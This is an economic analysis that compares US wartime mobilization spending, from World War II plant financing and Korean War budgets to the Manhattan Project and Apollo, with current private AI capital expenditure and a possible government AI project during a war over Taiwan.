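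The RFC tried to act on each request within 24 hours. Henderson, who was its chairman, reports that the RFC and its subsidiaries authorized $9.8 billion for war plants and related facilities from mid-1940 to the end of 1945. They authorized $5.1 billion of this in 1942, including $4.2 billion in the first half of the year, immediately after Pearl Harbor. The 1942 total was about 3.1 percent of GDP, and the same share of GDP today would be $1.0 trillion.

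That $1.0 trillion is a better counterpart to AI capital spending than the $13 trillion total, because it paid mainly for factories and machinery rather than soldiers and ammunition. It is only about a third more than what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. The figure somewhat overstates government spending in the comparison, since authorizations resemble budget authority and the RFC paid out part of the money later. But the RFC was responsible for only about half of federal spending on industrial plant.

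#### The public share of industrial investment

The Defense Plant Corporation financed more than 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion. American Affairs puts this at about two-thirds of all new industrial capacity, which seems too high for the corporation alone. The same article reports that companies used special tax write-offs for $6.5 billion of plant, roughly a quarter of all manufacturing investment. This implies total investment of about $26 billion, of which the corporation's share would be 35 percent. All federal agencies together authorized over $18 billion, or about 70 percent, so two-thirds is a reasonable estimate for the government as a whole.

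Most of the private remainder also had government help. The tax write-offs let companies deduct the cost of defense plants over five years, much faster than the usual rates of 5 percent a year for buildings and 10 percent for equipment.

Some support cost the government very little. Makers of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, hesitated to expand because demand was erratic. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) placed $1.9 billion in advance orders and canceled each one when a manufacturer bought the tool, so its final investment was a small fraction of that sum. A similar guarantee could keep suppliers of AI equipment producing through a financial panic, provided private customers eventually returned.

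#### Mistakes and postwar sales

The Defense Plant Corporation usually moved fast, but government auditors criticized it for "excessive disregard of cost" and found that it had never fully determined how much it had invested in each plant. Aluminum expansion was slow. In 1941 Jesse Jones, then the RFC's chairman, took over the aluminum negotiations and drafted a contract that favored Alcoa, the monopoly producer. Less than 10 percent of the planned new capacity was ready by Pearl Harbor, and aluminum shortages held up aircraft production through much of 1942. Even so, the country built more than 96,000 planes in 1944.

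After the war, the government sold many plants for a fraction of their original cost. Field considers the prices generally reasonable, since some sites were badly located for peacetime business and often attracted only one bidder. Owners scrapped most of the single-purpose machine tools, but the buildings could have lasting local benefits. *Was the Arsenal of Democracy an Engine of Mobility?* (Garin and Rothbaum 2020) compares counties that received large government-financed plants for reasons particular to the war with otherwise similar counties. Manufacturing employment rose by 30 percent in the counties with plants, and average production wages rose by 10 percent.

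A government that bought AI servers would probably recover less of its money, because a long war could use up most of their short working lives.

### Taxes, war bonds and capped interest rates

Federal receipts rose from 6.8 percent of GDP in fiscal 1940 to 20.9 percent in fiscal 1944. Congress extended the income tax to most workers, and in 1943 employers began withholding it from wages. Receipts covered about 44 percent of federal spending from fiscal 1941 through fiscal 1945, and the government borrowed the rest.

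The Treasury sold war bonds to households, which were earning more but had fewer goods to buy. It also borrowed heavily from banks, insurers and other companies. From 1942 the Federal Reserve held interest rates down by buying government debt whenever yields were about to rise above agreed ceilings of 0.375 percent on Treasury bills and about 2.5 percent on long-term bonds. As a result, the government's net interest costs grew only about three and a half times between fiscal 1940 and fiscal 1945, while its debt to the public grew five and a half times, to $235 billion.

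Gross federal debt rose from 52 percent of GDP in 1940 to 118 percent in 1945, and peaked at 122 percent in 1946. The deficit was largest in fiscal 1943, at 30.3 percent of GDP. The same share of today's GDP would be $10 trillion. The government had far more room to borrow then, because debt held by the public was 44 percent of GDP when the buildup began, less than half of today's ratio.

### Did mobilization make industry more productive?

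Spending figures do not measure how efficiently industry turned the money into goods. Economic historians disagree about that efficiency and about whether the war left industry more productive.

The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2016 that the war was an "economic miracle" for American productivity. Shipyards and aircraft factories learned to make each unit with far less labor, and in his view industry kept what it had learned. Alexander Field argues the opposite in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023). He estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing, or output relative to the labor and capital used, fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945 and by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948.

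Field blames the sudden switch to unfamiliar products, followed by shortages, hoarding and interrupted production. Workers became much faster at building particular bombers and cargo ships, but production of most of these models ended with the war, so the skills had little later use.

The disagreement depends partly on how to count government-owned factories. Field's 2018 estimate included only privately owned capital and showed a decline of 0.55 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025) adds government-owned plant, which increased manufacturing capital by about 50 percent in 1944. The decline steepens to 1.4 percent a year because the same output is now divided by more capital.

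The starting year also affects the results. Gordon measures growth in the whole economy from 1940, when many factories were still idle, so his wartime gain includes some recovery from the Depression. Field starts in 1941, when the economy was closer to full capacity. His estimates for the war years themselves are less certain because nobody had a good way to compare the output of different weapons. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. Productivity looks much better if the B-29 was also three times as useful than if its higher price was mostly inflation.

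The war's effect on productivity looks better in evidence from individual production lines. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) used archival data on wartime aircraft production and found that larger government orders raised productivity. The gains were concentrated in plants short of capacity, which improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. This is compatible with Field's result, because a factory can keep getting better at building one aircraft while manufacturing as a whole loses output every time it changes products.

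Field's explanation suggests that a wartime government would get more computing for its money by paying experienced companies to keep building familiar data centers than by bringing in companies new to the work. The experienced companies would avoid much of the disruption that carmakers faced when they switched to making bombers, but they would still lose efficiency if parts were scarce.

### How well the 1940s fit the present

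Some advocates cite World War II as a model for AI policy. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, for example, proposes a national AGI consortium based partly on the War Production Board, which directed wartime industry. But the United States in 1940 had several advantages that would be hard to reproduce.

The first was a large reserve of idle workers and factories. Nearly one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, according to a Macmillan history textbook. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, gives a lower rate of 10.9 percent for May 1940, falling to 1.5 percent by August 1945. By employing these people, the country could produce weapons without an equal cut in civilian living standards. Rockoff notes that real consumer spending was higher in every year of the war than in 1940, though price controls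 and the disappearance of new cars make the comparison uncertain. An economy already near full employment would have to take much more of a $12 trillion increase from consumption and other investment.

Mobilization also depended on a threat that persuaded the public to accept rationing, high taxes and conscription. Two years of war in Europe had not been enough to persuade them. By December 1941 the United States had done barely 5 percent of its real defense spending for 1940 to 1945, according to Field, and had rationed almost nothing except machine tools. If a war over Taiwan did not touch American territory, the public mood might be closer to that of 1941 than 1942. In that case, the $1.8 trillion equivalent of fiscal 1941 would be a more realistic guide to spending than $13 trillion.

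The United States could produce most of the materials it needed. The main exception was natural rubber, which came from Asian territories that Japan soon overran. Losing that supply is the closest wartime parallel to losing Taiwan's chips. The German company I.G. Farben had already developed a synthetic substitute in the late 1920s and licensed it to Standard Oil of New Jersey. The RFC and its subsidiaries authorized $1.06 billion for synthetic rubber plants, equivalent to about $190 billion today as a share of GDP, and the Defense Plant Corporation financed 51 of them. Even with proven chemistry and almost unlimited money, the country needed several years to replace natural rubber imports. The new industry had produced more than a million tons by 1945.

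## The Korean War: a budget that more than tripled in a year

North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950, six days before fiscal 1951 began. In that fiscal year, Congress gave the Pentagon 3.4 times as much budget authority as in the year before. The United States was near full employment, fought a limited war and kept a working private economy. The Korean War is therefore a more plausible model for a modern surge than World War II, though the money took years to reach the companies that built the weapons.

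### A plan without a price

In early 1950 President Harry Truman wanted to keep military spending low. His defense secretary, Louis Johnson, had promised to hold the budget to $13 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000). As late as May, Truman asked Johnson to look for another $500 million in cuts, according to Ojserkis's *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*.

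Other officials thought the country was dangerously weak. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists had taken power in China that October. In January 1950, Truman ordered a review of national security policy, led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning. The resulting National Security Council paper, NSC-68, called for a rapid buildup of conventional and nuclear forces.

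The drafters' best estimate of the cost was about $40 billion a year, three times Johnson's ceiling. They left the figure out because it might have got the proposal rejected. Truman asked for an estimate anyway, and the paper was still under study when North Korea attacked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* suggests the paper might have been little remembered without the attack.

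Historians disagree about what would have happened without the war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Truman would probably have approved a smaller increase. Ojserkis doubts it. Truman told Congress in 1951 that a smaller buildup would have gone ahead even without the war, but in 1953 he told a journalist that the country would have disarmed completely.

Truman approved NSC-68 in September 1950, three months after North Korea invaded the South. Because of the crisis, money became available for a program that officials had already designed. If a war over Taiwan began before the government had a comparable plan for AI, the first appropriations would probably go to the ships and missiles already on the military's lists.

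### The supplementals

Truman made his first wartime request to Congress in July 1950, asking for $10.5 billion for the armed forces, according to the House Committee on Appropriations' *Supplemental estimates of appropriation for the Armed Forces* (1950). A week later he asked for another $4 billion for military aid to other countries, in a letter published by the Truman Library (1950). He signed the first supplemental appropriation on September 27. Together with the regular budget, it gave the US military about $25 billion for the year.

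Chinese troops attacked in force in late November and drove the American-led armies back. On December 1 Truman asked for $16.8 billion more, which would bring the year's total to $41.8 billion. He told Congress in his message (Truman Library, 1950) that officials had been preparing a request before the Chinese attack, and that even this was not a war budget, which would need far more money. He signed the second supplemental on January 6, 1951.

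The new danger also led planners to shorten the timetable. They had meant to complete the buildup by mid-1954, but in the budgets they sent to Congress in April 1951, they moved the date to mid-1952, according to the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III*. Truman asked for $60.7 billion for fiscal 1952.

Ojserkis argues that the decisive choices came between June 25 and September 19, 1950, and that later events changed the scale only slightly. The general direction may well have been settled by then, but only about a third of the first year's increase in budget authority came before December, so China's entry probably had a large effect on the size of the increase.

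The December request also included $1.05 billion for the Atomic Energy Commission, mostly to expand production of material for nuclear weapons. The same share of GDP today would be about $105 billion, or one-seventh of what the four technology companies plan to invest in 2026. Congress can evidently put a large sum into one technology in a single supplemental appropriation when officials already have plants they want to build.

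### Budget authority and outlays

The table uses figures from the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024). The first two money columns cover the Pentagon alone. The share of GDP covers all national defense, and the last column applies that share to today's $33 trillion economy.

| Fiscal year | Budget authority (billions of dollars) | Outlays (billions of dollars) | National defense outlays, share of GDP | Same share today (trillions of dollars) |
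|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 14.1 | 11.7 | 4.9% | 1.6 |
| 1951 | 47.5 | 19.6 | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| 1952 | 60.2 | 38.7 | 12.9% | 4.3 |
| 1953 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 13.8% | 4.6 |
| 1954 | 34.3 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 4.2 |

Budget authority rose by $33.4 billion in the first year of the war, but outlays rose by only $7.9 billion. Outlays peaked a year after budget authority did. In fiscal 1954, after the armistice of July 1953, the Pentagon spent more than Congress appropriated in new funds because it was still paying for earlier orders.

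In an April 1951 budget letter (Truman Library, 1951), Truman forecast military spending of $19.4 billion for fiscal 1951 and $39.5 billion for fiscal 1952, both within about 2 percent of actual outlays. Some later accounts are much less careful. The Council on Foreign Relations, for example, writes that the United States spent $58 billion on defense in fiscal 1951, almost three times what the Pentagon paid out.

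Because of the lag, the comparison with AI investment depends heavily on which year is used. National defense outlays rose by 2.3 percent of GDP in the first year, equivalent to about $760 billion today. If a war eliminated the four companies' planned $740 billion in AI spending, the government would need almost the entire first-year increase to replace it. By the third year, the increase over fiscal 1950 was equivalent to $2.9 trillion, and replacing the companies' spending would take about 25 percent of it.

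A buildup affects industry before it shows up in outlays. Hickman (1955), in *The Korean Expansion*, points out that companies start work when they receive orders, and their unfinished goods are first counted as private inventories. A firm government order could likewise let an AI equipment maker expand before the Treasury paid, provided someone financed the work in the meantime.

### Weapons, soldiers and the cost of Korea itself

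Budget authority for procurement rose sixfold in one year, from $3.7 billion to $22.3 billion. Procurement and research together accounted for 57 percent of the Pentagon's increase. They account for 36 percent of the Pentagon's regular funding today and 80 percent of its 2025 reconciliation money. The Korean War share is about midway between those figures, so it is a reasonable guide to how a wartime increase might be divided.

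Almost all of that 57 percent was procurement. Research and development doubled, but from such a small base that it accounted for only 2 percent of the increase. The military mainly wanted more of what industry could already make. Of the $60.7 billion that Truman requested for fiscal 1952, $14.5 billion was for planes. The number of people on active duty, who all needed pay, food and housing, also rose from 1.5 million in 1950 to 3.3 million a year later.

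Truman explained in his 1951 budget letter that the main emphasis was on preparing for an all-out war, with reserves of equipment and factories that could expand quickly, though he did not divide the money between Korea and the wider Cold War buildup. Ojserkis agrees that the buildup owed more to fear of Soviet strength in Central Europe than to the fighting in Korea.

Spending after the armistice gives a rough idea of the split. Pentagon outlays fell from $43.4 billion in fiscal 1953 to $35.2 billion in fiscal 1955, still three times the prewar level. That drop reversed about a quarter of the wartime increase. As a share of GDP, national defense spending fell from 13.8 percent to 10.5 percent, reversing a little over a third of its wartime rise.

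On this evidence, the war itself accounted for perhaps a quarter to a third of the peak increase. This estimate is crude because some of the decline came from finishing one-time purchases for the buildup, and new Cold War programs may have absorbed money that had paid for the war. But most of the increase clearly outlasted the fighting. A short war over Taiwan could also leave defense spending high for many years if it convinced Congress that a longer struggle with China had begun.

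### The surge in today's economy

The Korean surge would be equivalent to an increase of between $2.4 trillion and $3.55 trillion a year today, depending on the method.

| Method | Calculation | Yearly budget in today's terms | Increase over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year multiple | $1.0 trillion × 3.4 | $3.40 trillion | $2.40 trillion |
| Rise in share of GDP | $1.0 trillion + 8.9% of $33 trillion | $3.94 trillion | $2.94 trillion |
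| Peak share of GDP | 13.8% of $33 trillion | $4.55 trillion | $3.55 trillion |

The first-year multiple gives the lowest result mainly because it stops at fiscal 1951. By fiscal 1952, budget authority was 4.3 times the prewar level, which would give $4.3 trillion today. The multiple also measures the spending Congress permitted. Outlays, the money actually spent, were only 1.7 times the prewar level in the first year and peaked at 3.7 times in the third.

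The other two results differ because defense took 4.9 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950 and takes about 3.1 percent now, so reaching the Korean War peak today would require a larger increase than it did then. The rise of 8.9 points is the better guide to a future increase because it measures how much more of the economy the government shifted to defense.

Hickman's figures, from the national accounts of the time, support the peak, with national security spending at 14.1 percent of gross national product in both 1952 and 1953. They show a smaller rise of 7.7 percentage points, partly because the starting figure covers calendar 1950, which included six months of war. Using that rise would reduce the modern equivalent to about $2.5 trillion.

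In April 1951 Truman expected military and other security programs to need about 20 percent of national output by mid-1952. The same share of today's output would be $6.6 trillion. Actual spending was well below 20 percent.

Adjusted only for inflation, US defense budget authority during the Korean War peaked in fiscal 1952 at $870 billion in 2025 dollars, less than the Pentagon received in 2026.

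### How private industry fared

Private investment did not collapse as it had in 1942. Private employment rose by almost 1.5 million between 1950 and 1953, even though the armed forces took in another 2.1 million people. It had fallen by more than 2 million from 1942 to 1945.

The economy was already expanding quickly when the war began. According to Hickman, private investment and total output grew faster in percentage terms in the first half of 1950 than at any later point through 1952. Unemployment was down to 5 percent, so industry had few spare workers.

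The first problem was that consumers, remembering the shortages of World War II, rushed to buy cars, appliances and other durable goods before they ran out. This pushed up demand months before the government had spent much on weapons. Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, and price officials canceled recent price increases by Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, Leviero reported in *President Proclaims a National Emergency*.

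#### The Defense Production Act

In July 1950 Truman asked Congress for power to set priorities for scarce materials and limit their civilian use, according to the Otago Daily Times' *National Mobilisation Appeal* (1950). In September Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which remains in force in amended form. It let the government require companies to fill defense orders ahead of civilian ones. It also authorized loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments for companies that expanded defense production, along with temporary controls on prices, wages and credit.

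Steel, copper and aluminum went into almost every weapon and machine, so officials could steer much of industry by controlling those three metals. From mid-1951 they used a system called the Controlled Materials Plan:

1. Government agencies estimated how much of each metal their programs would need in the coming quarter. Some agencies represented the military and others represented civilian industries.
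2. Mobilization officials compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a quota.
3. The agencies divided their quotas among manufacturers, who passed part of their share on to subcontractors.
4. Manufacturers used these allotments to order metal from the mills.

Civilian factories could keep operating with whatever quota of metal they received. The quotas were much less disruptive than the 1942 halt to car production, but they still gave the military first claim on the metal.

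Credit controls reduced civilian demand less directly. The Federal Reserve required larger down payments and faster repayment on loans for cars, appliances and new houses. Families who could not meet the terms had to delay these purchases, which freed materials and workers for defense.

#### Five-year write-offs

In World War II the Defense Plant Corporation bought factories and leased them to manufacturers. During the Korean War the government relied more on tax breaks to persuade companies to build their own. The main tax break was accelerated amortization, a five-year write-off that Congress had also offered in World War II. A company applied for a certificate stating that a new plant was necessary for defense, and officials decided how much of the cost qualified.

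Suppose a company spent $100 million on a factory building. At the usual rate of 5 percent, it would deduct $5 million a year for 20 years. With a certificate for the full cost, it would deduct $20 million a year for five years. If the tax rate were 50 percent, the extra $15 million deduction would lower its tax bill by $7.5 million a year, or $37.5 million over the five years. The company would then pay $37.5 million more in tax over the next 15 years, because it would have already deducted the building's full cost.

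The certificate therefore worked like an interest-free loan from the Treasury. The company still had to raise the $100 million and bear the risk that demand would fall after the war, but it recovered much of its money while military orders were strong. The government needed little cash in advance and did not have to manage factories. The arrangement could attract private money only while companies had profits to tax and could still borrow.

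The five-year wartime write-off would do very little for AI data centers today. Alphabet already writes off its servers over six years in its published accounts, which is close to the wartime schedule. Since 2025, tax law has let companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once. Faster write-offs could still help with the buildings, but those are a minority of the cost.

### Higher taxes and cuts elsewhere

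Truman wanted to pay for the buildup as it happened. In July, the day after he sent Congress the first military request, he asked the Senate Finance Committee for quick tax increases (Truman 1950). He signed the Revenue Act of 1950 on September 23. Congress added a tax on excess profits around the end of the year and raised income taxes again in 1951. In his January 1951 budget message (American Presidency Project), Truman argued that the budget should be balanced because high defense spending might last a long time.

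Federal taxes rose by 4.0 percent of GDP during the war, while defense spending rose by 8.9 percent of GDP, according to 4lights's *We used to pay for surges in defense spending*. The defense figure matches the official tables. By these figures, higher taxes covered about 45 percent of the increase in defense spending.

Reductions elsewhere in the budget covered about as much. Defense Department figures imply that other federal spending fell from about $29 billion in fiscal 1950 to $23 billion in fiscal 1953. As a share of GDP, it fell by 4.2 percentage points, partly because the economy was growing. Extra borrowing covered only the remaining 0.7 points or so of the defense increase. The government ran a surplus in fiscal 1951 because it collected the new taxes before most of the weapons bills came due.

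Repeating this today would require about $1.3 trillion in new taxes and $1.4 trillion in cuts elsewhere each year. The cuts would be very difficult for Congress to make because most federal spending outside defense now goes to pensions, health care and interest. Raising taxes would also be very difficult because they already take a larger share of the economy than they did before the Korean War. The January 1950 budget (Truman Library, 1950) projected receipts of $37.3 billion, only about 13 percent of GDP.

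Congress has also become less willing to raise taxes for defense. 4lights calculates that before 1980, a rise in defense spending of 1 percent of GDP over three years came with an average tax increase of 0.42 percent of GDP, but after 1980 it came with an average tax cut of 1.49 percent. The tax cuts of the early 1980s and 2000s, which presidents proposed for reasons other than war, probably explain much of the later average. Still, taxes fell by 0.9 percent of GDP during the Iraq War, so borrowing would probably pay for much more of a future surge than it did in Korea.

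### How well Korea fits the present

The Korean War is a better precedent than World War II for the size of a surge. Truman's government didn't have the idle workers that were available in 1940, so it had to move people and materials away from other uses, as a government would today. It still raised defense spending by almost 9 percent of GDP within three years.

The political conditions are also more realistic. The United States was fighting a limited war far from home, against an enemy that could not attack American factories. Hickman found that security spending took about the same share of the economy in 1951 as in 1941, when the country was neutral for most of the year. The public accepted a large buildup without total war, though it feared that a third world war might be close.

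The financial comparison is weaker. Federal debt was still high in 1950, but it had been shrinking relative to the economy since 1946, and the government had more room to raise taxes. Debt held by the public is now about as large as GDP. Spending an extra $2.9 trillion a year, mainly with borrowed money, could push up interest rates. Technology companies that depend increasingly on lenders would then find it harder to keep investing, even if the war did not damage their data centers.

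The largest difference is in the supply of materials. During the Korean War, American mills made most of the steel and aluminum that mobilization officials allocated, and higher orders gave the mills a reason to expand. The United States had not lost a foreign supplier of anything as hard to replace as advanced chips. If a war stopped shipments from Taiwan, priority rules could move the remaining chips from commercial data centers to military or government ones, but they could not quickly increase the total, however much money Congress provided.

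## The Manhattan Project and Apollo: how much went to one technology

Research and development received only 2 percent of the Pentagon's budget increase in the first year of the Korean War. The Manhattan Project and Apollo, the program that landed astronauts on the moon, are the usual examples of large government spending on a single technology. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI (Berg and Ho 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both very expensive for their time, but each took a much smaller share of the economy than AI investment does today.

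### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The original estimate was about $148 million through 1944. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department practically unlimited funding, although they knew almost nothing about the project.

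The bomb was a small part of the war budget. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, or 0.6 percent of the about $3.3 trillion spent on the whole war. The United States spent more than three times as much on tanks as on the bomb.

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that about 80 percent of the project's money went to the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, received 4 percent. Nobody knew which production method would work best, so the government paid for several at once. Nearly three-quarters of all spending through 1945 was for "plant," which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-time costs. In this respect the project was closer to building AI data centers than to an ordinary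 research program.

Sources disagree about when Manhattan Project spending peaked. The Congressional Research Service says 1946, at 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal outlays, while Brookings says 1944. The Service's percentages fit 1944 better. Federal outlays were about 44 percent of GDP in fiscal 1944 but only 25 percent in fiscal 1946, so a project costing 0.4 percent of GDP would have taken 0.9 percent of outlays in 1944 and 1.6 percent in 1946. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* also shows monthly expenses peaking around 1944.

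### Other wartime research

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, paid universities and companies to work on radar, rockets, penicillin and dozens of other problems. It also ran the early research on atomic fission until the Army took over in mid-1943. Its budget grew from $6.2 million in fiscal 1941 to $39.6 million in fiscal 1942 and $142.5 million in fiscal 1943, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). By mid-1946 it had spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts.

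The OSRD cost about a quarter as much as the Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat argue that it is sometimes a better model for a crisis, because it could work on many urgent problems at once. But its low cost is a poor guide to the cost of frontier AI, because a radar laboratory needed talented people and modest equipment, while a frontier AI developer also needs data centers worth many billions of dollars.

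Together, the OSRD and the Manhattan Project took about 1 percent of US war spending. If a modern war caused an increase in defense spending on the scale of the Korean War's, about $2.9 trillion a year, and AI received the same 1 percent of it, AI would get $29 billion a year. That is 4 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026.

### Apollo, at 0.4 or 0.8 percent of GDP

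Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* The Congressional Research Service uses a NASA figure of $19.4 billion. Overhead probably explains most of the difference, since The Planetary Society's total includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and other indirect costs.

Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's spending that year at 0.4 percent of GDP. Berg and Ho use 0.8 percent, which covers all of NASA.

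The dollar amounts don't quite match these percentages. The Congressional Research Service gives $3.0 billion for Apollo and $4.5 billion for NASA, which would put NASA at 0.6 percent of GDP. But CBS News' *Apollo 11* reports that NASA took about 4.4 percent of the federal budget in 1966, twice the Research Service's 2.2 percent for Apollo. NASA would then have spent about $6 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP. The $4.5 billion probably leaves out some of the agency's costs, such as construction or staff.

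Apollo's average share of GDP was much lower than its peak. In *Project Apollo 1960*, Dreier calculates that a program taking the same share of the economy would have cost $655 billion in 2020, when GDP was about $21 trillion. That is about 3 percent of one year's GDP, or an average of 0.2 percent a year over 14 years.

### The same shares today

| Program | Peak share of GDP | Same share today (billions of dollars a year) | Four companies' 2026 capex as a multiple |
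|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | 132 | 5.6 |
| Apollo alone | 0.4% | 132 | 5.6 |
| All of NASA | 0.8% | 264 | 2.8 |

The total costs are also small compared with current investment. Scaled by share of GDP, the Manhattan Project would cost about $350 billion today and Apollo about $1 trillion. At their 2026 rate, the four companies spend $350 billion in less than six months and $1 trillion in less than a year and a half.

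Frontier developers probably account for less than $370 billion of that capex, but even half that amount would exceed the Manhattan Project's peak. The comparison also makes the government programs look relatively larger, because their costs, unlike capex, include staff wages.

The two programs needed more than money to succeed. The Congressional Research Service compares them with federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. That research cost more in total, $118 billion in 2008 dollars, but is generally considered less successful. Its funding was spread over 35 years and never exceeded about 0.1 percent of GDP. Energy officials also had to pursue cheap, clean and secure energy all at once, and their inventions had to sell in a private market. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one concrete goal, and the government was the customer. A wartime AI project could have a similarly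 narrow goal, such as training one very large model, but most AI customers today are private.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated how much computing a national project started by the US government could assemble. In their scenario, the project brings private companies' AI chips under one organization and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA did at their peaks, or between $122 billion and $244 billion a year. They assume ample money and political support, and ask whether there would be enough chips and electricity.

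They conclude that by the end of 2027 the project could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations in a training run, the long computation that produces a model. That is about 10,000 times as much computing as OpenAI used for GPT-4 and 500 times as much as xAI used for Grok 3, the largest run at the time. A run that large would put the project about two years ahead of the trend.

Their first calculation starts from the money:

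1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware.
2. In the first year, each dollar of hardware buys 22 billion operations per second. This improves by 30 percent a year.
3. The chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed.
4. Using less precise arithmetic doubles the speed.

The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. At $122 billion a year it would be half that.

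The second calculation starts from the supply of chips. Berg and Ho value the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion after depreciation, and project purchases of about $230 billion a year. Together these would provide the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they estimate could perform 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. With the first calculation's speed and efficiency assumptions, the same chips would perform just under 2 × 10²⁹ operations, close to their headline figure.

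Supplying the electricity looks manageable in Berg and Ho's analysis. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could give the project's orders priority under the Defense Production Act. Berg and Ho estimate that the power plants would cost only about $8 billion.

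#### New money and pooled chips

Very little of the two-year gain comes from additional money. Berg and Ho observe that $244 billion a year is roughly what American companies would spend on Nvidia's AI hardware anyway if its sales kept growing on trend. The government could therefore pay for all of this hardware without adding many chips to the country's total.

Pooling the chips accounts for about one of the two years. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which is roughly a year's progress when training runs grow fourfold a year. Two years of such growth is a sixteenfold increase, so another factor of three or four remains to be explained. Most of it presumably comes from devoting a larger share of the pooled chips to a single run.

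Pooling costs the Treasury much less than buying new chips, at least if the government doesn't fully compensate the owners. But it can happen only once, and it takes computing away from cloud customers, smaller developers and other users. The possible gain also shrinks as frontier developers acquire a larger share of the world's chips on their own.

#### A war over Taiwan

Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan would make it harder for Nvidia to supply the hardware, but it could also give the government a stronger reason to push ahead. The war would mainly threaten the new purchases, because pooling uses chips that companies have already installed.

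OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a government project that pooled half of the total would have had about four times as much as OpenAI. But OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If the war stopped new deliveries, pooling would make up for about one year of lost growth and could not be repeated.

Time is a constraint as well as chips, because developers usually run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run. Berg and Ho think these experiments are partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required more work than expected. Money and pooled chips could shorten this stage only somewhat.

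#### How capex has overtaken the estimate

Private companies have since spent far more than Berg and Ho estimated for a national project. The four companies' planned capex for 2026 is three to six times the project's estimated yearly budget. They will probably spend $440 billion to $480 billion on chips, servers and networking equipment alone, about twice the $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho projected for hardware.

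Those figures include spending abroad. Epoch AI estimates that spending in the United States alone was 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, which is still three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share and almost twice NASA's. The world probably also has about as many AI chips as Berg and Ho expected an American project to have a year later. If the world's AI computing power doubled in 2026, after tripling in 2025, it would reach the equivalent of 24 million to 32 million H100s.

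As a result, a budget that would have paid for almost the entire American AI buildout in the 2025 estimate would now pay for only part of it. Government spending of $132 billion a year equals about 18 percent of the four companies' capex, so it would add that share if private investment continued, or replace that share if private investment collapsed. Because private companies now own many more chips, control over existing chips has become more valuable relative to a Manhattan-sized appropriation.

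### Does defense research attract private money or displace it?

An extra $132 billion of government spending might raise total spending by more or less than $132 billion. Companies could invest more, perhaps because public contracts pay for laboratories they can also use for their own projects. Or they could invest less, because the government has hired the engineers they need. Economists call these effects crowding in and crowding out.

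The best evidence for crowding in comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), which studies 26 industries in 26 developed countries from 1987 to 2009 and a separate set of French data from 1980 to 2015. The paper uses changes in defense research that had little to do with an industry's prospects. A simple comparison of public and private research could mislead, because governments may favor industries that are already thriving or try to rescue those in trouble.

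Wars, terrorist attacks and elections change a country's total defense research budget, and some industries, such as aerospace, always get more of it than others. The economists therefore predicted how much defense money each industry would receive by multiplying each country's total by an industry share based on American and French data. They used these predictions to isolate the effect of public funding on private research.

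In their preferred estimate, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies in the same industry to increase their own research spending by about 5 percent the following year. Given the standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent. The French industry data gave a smaller effect of about 3.5 percent. For American aerospace in 2002, the preferred estimate implies that $3.0 billion of defense research led to $1.9 billion of additional private research, or 64 cents per public dollar.

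Moretti and colleagues found that neither military spending on wages nor military purchases other than research predicted private research. This makes it less likely that companies were preparing for larger weapons orders instead of responding to research funding, though it does not rule it out. They also found that the additional research raised productivity only modestly.

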